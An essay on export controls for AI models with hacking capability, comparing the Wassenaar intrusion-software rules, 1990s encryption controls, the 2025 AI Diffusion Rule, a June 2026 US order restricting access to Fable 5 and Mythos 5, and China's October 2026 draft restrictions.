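Governments have tried before to control knowledge about attacking computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among more than 40 countries to coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013, partly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, its members added controls related to "intrusion software", which is roughly software that gets past a computer's protections to take data or change how its programs run. The controls covered tools for producing and operating such software, and the technology for developing it.

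That last part covered much more than spyware. Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a Dutch company's program and sends the company a proof of concept and an explanation of how an attacker could get past the program's protections. Her report may contain the information needed to develop intrusion software, so she might have needed an export licence to send it. Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that renegotiated the controls, wrote for Luta Security that the wording inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and that this threatened defenders with "catastrophic delays".

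The Commerce Department proposed an American version of the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on intrusion software in 2015 and shelved it after companies and researchers objected. In 2017 the Wassenaar members added exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents. These exemptions depend on why people are exchanging the information, because its content can be the same whether it goes to the software's maker or to a thief.

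Moussouris thinks the June order repeated the mistake, and she has a good case on one point, since the order had no exemption for defensive work. It applied equally to a hospital's security team and an intelligence officer. But the Wassenaar exemptions would be hard to copy for a model. A researcher who reports a flaw knows who will read the report and why she is sending it, but a programmer and a thief can send Fable 5 the same repair request.

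The encryption controls of the 1990s, which the government gave up trying to enforce strictly, also raised the question of what counts as an export. In 1994 the State Department, which ran the controls at the time, let anyone export Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which has encryption programs printed in it, but required a licence for a disk containing the same programs. A foreign reader could type the programs in from the book. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts labelled as munitions, and after the June order Moussouris joked about a new shirt with "fix this code" on the front.

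Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls have historically worked far less well on digital goods than on physical ones. Encryption is the usual example, but its users had their own copies, which no government could recall, while Fable 5's users had no copies of the model. Enforcement was therefore much easier in June than in the 1990s, even though the legal basis was weaker.

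### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration had dealt more directly with what to control in its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, which limited chip exports and put closed model weights under export control for the first time. Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) reported that the rule set national caps on chips, with an exception for small orders. According to Li (2025), it initially covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ computing operations or more, and developers would have needed authorisation to send the weights to a broad set of countries. It also covered some weights that foreign developers had trained on chips made with American technology.

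The rule applied to every developer above a published threshold, and it controlled a file that can cross a border. If it had been in force in June 2026, Anthropic would probably have needed authorisation to store Fable 5's weights in many foreign data centres, but the programmer in Toronto could have kept using the model.

The department never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so with the chip rule of November 2026. Just Security points out that the administration dropped the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", and a year later imposed a much broader restriction on one company.

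### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), proposed its own controls, which take a different approach to hosted models. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of those whose export China prohibits or restricts. A prohibited technology cannot leave the country, while a restricted one needs a licence.

Two of the entries concern hacking. China would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. A ministry spokesperson said the malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, military and government systems, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, Xinhua, 2026).

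The draft also restricts large models whatever they are used for. According to the translation in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a model would need a licence if its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. The draft would prohibit exporting models trained on what China calls its "core data" and then offered as a service.

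| | US rule, January 2025 | Lutnick's letter, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters or a global top-ten ranking |
| What needs a licence | Sending the weights abroad | Any access by a foreign person | Transferring the technology, including installing the model abroad |
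| Foreign use over the internet | Free | Needs a licence | Free for restricted models |
| Outcome | Never enforced | Withdrawn after 18 days | Still a draft in late October |

The spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. A Chinese company therefore needs a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad. It also needs one to install the model on its own foreign cloud, but would get that licence automatically. It needs no licence if it keeps the model in China and foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Under a rule like this, Anthropic could have continued to serve the programmer in Toronto.

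The spokesperson applied this exemption to restricted large models, so it is unclear whether it also covers the hacking entries. A Chinese company could offer malicious code through a website without sending the underlying technology abroad. If the exemption covered that service, foreign criminals could buy the output of technology that China bars its companies from exporting. The entry on finding vulnerabilities could also repeat the Wassenaar problem, because defenders use the same tools.

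Numerical thresholds let a company predict which rules apply to it. Anthropic could not do this in June. But size is a poor measure of hacking ability, because a smaller model can be trained specifically for security work. The top-ten condition comes closer to measuring ability, but it changes as other models improve, as does the baseline of the CJS scale.

The draft would also do little about models that are already public. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese-language analysis, finds that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. Only ERNIE, whose weights are private, cannot benefit from the exemption for published technology. New open releases are not exempt, but they would get automatic licences.

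This leaves out public models such as GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, publishing the weights two weeks later. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 completed an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Attackers anywhere can already download a model that is nearly as good on this test as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April.

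China probably wants to do more than stop attacks. 荣 traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent whose developer moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials ordered the parties to undo the sale, and in August 2026 the developer said it was independent again. The draft fits a concern about such deals, because it covers transfers of ownership, licences to use a technology abroad and changes of control.

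Companies must already register before they export anything on the proposed list, but registration is not a licence. On 23 October the Chinese developer MiniMax said it had registered the open release and foreign licensing of some of its models, Token Runner reports. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

### Fast, available and reversible

Officials who wanted Fable 5 offline on 12 June had few other legal tools. Testing under the executive order was voluntary, Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and a public rule would have taken months. Just Security criticised the secrecy of Commerce's order but conceded that the department might have no alternative to private directives unless the government would consider broader AI safety rules. Mayer Brown likewise describes officials as using the tools they had against what they saw as a significant threat.

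The letter was also easy to withdraw. Lutnick narrowed the control after two weeks and ended it four days later, without needing a vote or a new regulation. The Wassenaar members took four years to exempt ordinary security work. Officials who act on incomplete evidence should use a measure they can quickly correct, and a letter is quicker to correct than a statute or a treaty.

Some of the order's effects outlasted it. Lutnick could restore access for Canadian customers, but he couldn't make them confident that it would continue. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown before the G7 summit as a warning against depending too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

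The legal doubts also make export controls a less dependable emergency tool than they seemed in June. The June order worked because Anthropic complied the same evening and chose to negotiate. A developer that trusted the old BIS opinions could immediately ask a court to block such an order, and some developers might risk the penalties and keep their models online while they waited. If the court agreed that remote use is not an export, the government would lose this power while the emergency was still under way.

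As a more orderly next step, Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, BIS's temporary category for items not yet on its permanent control list. Once officials had decided which technical features of a model worried them, they could publish a control in that category, and every developer would know the threshold in advance. This would answer the complaint that the June order singled out one company. The control would still not clearly cover people who use a model over the internet, unless Congress extended the law to remote access.
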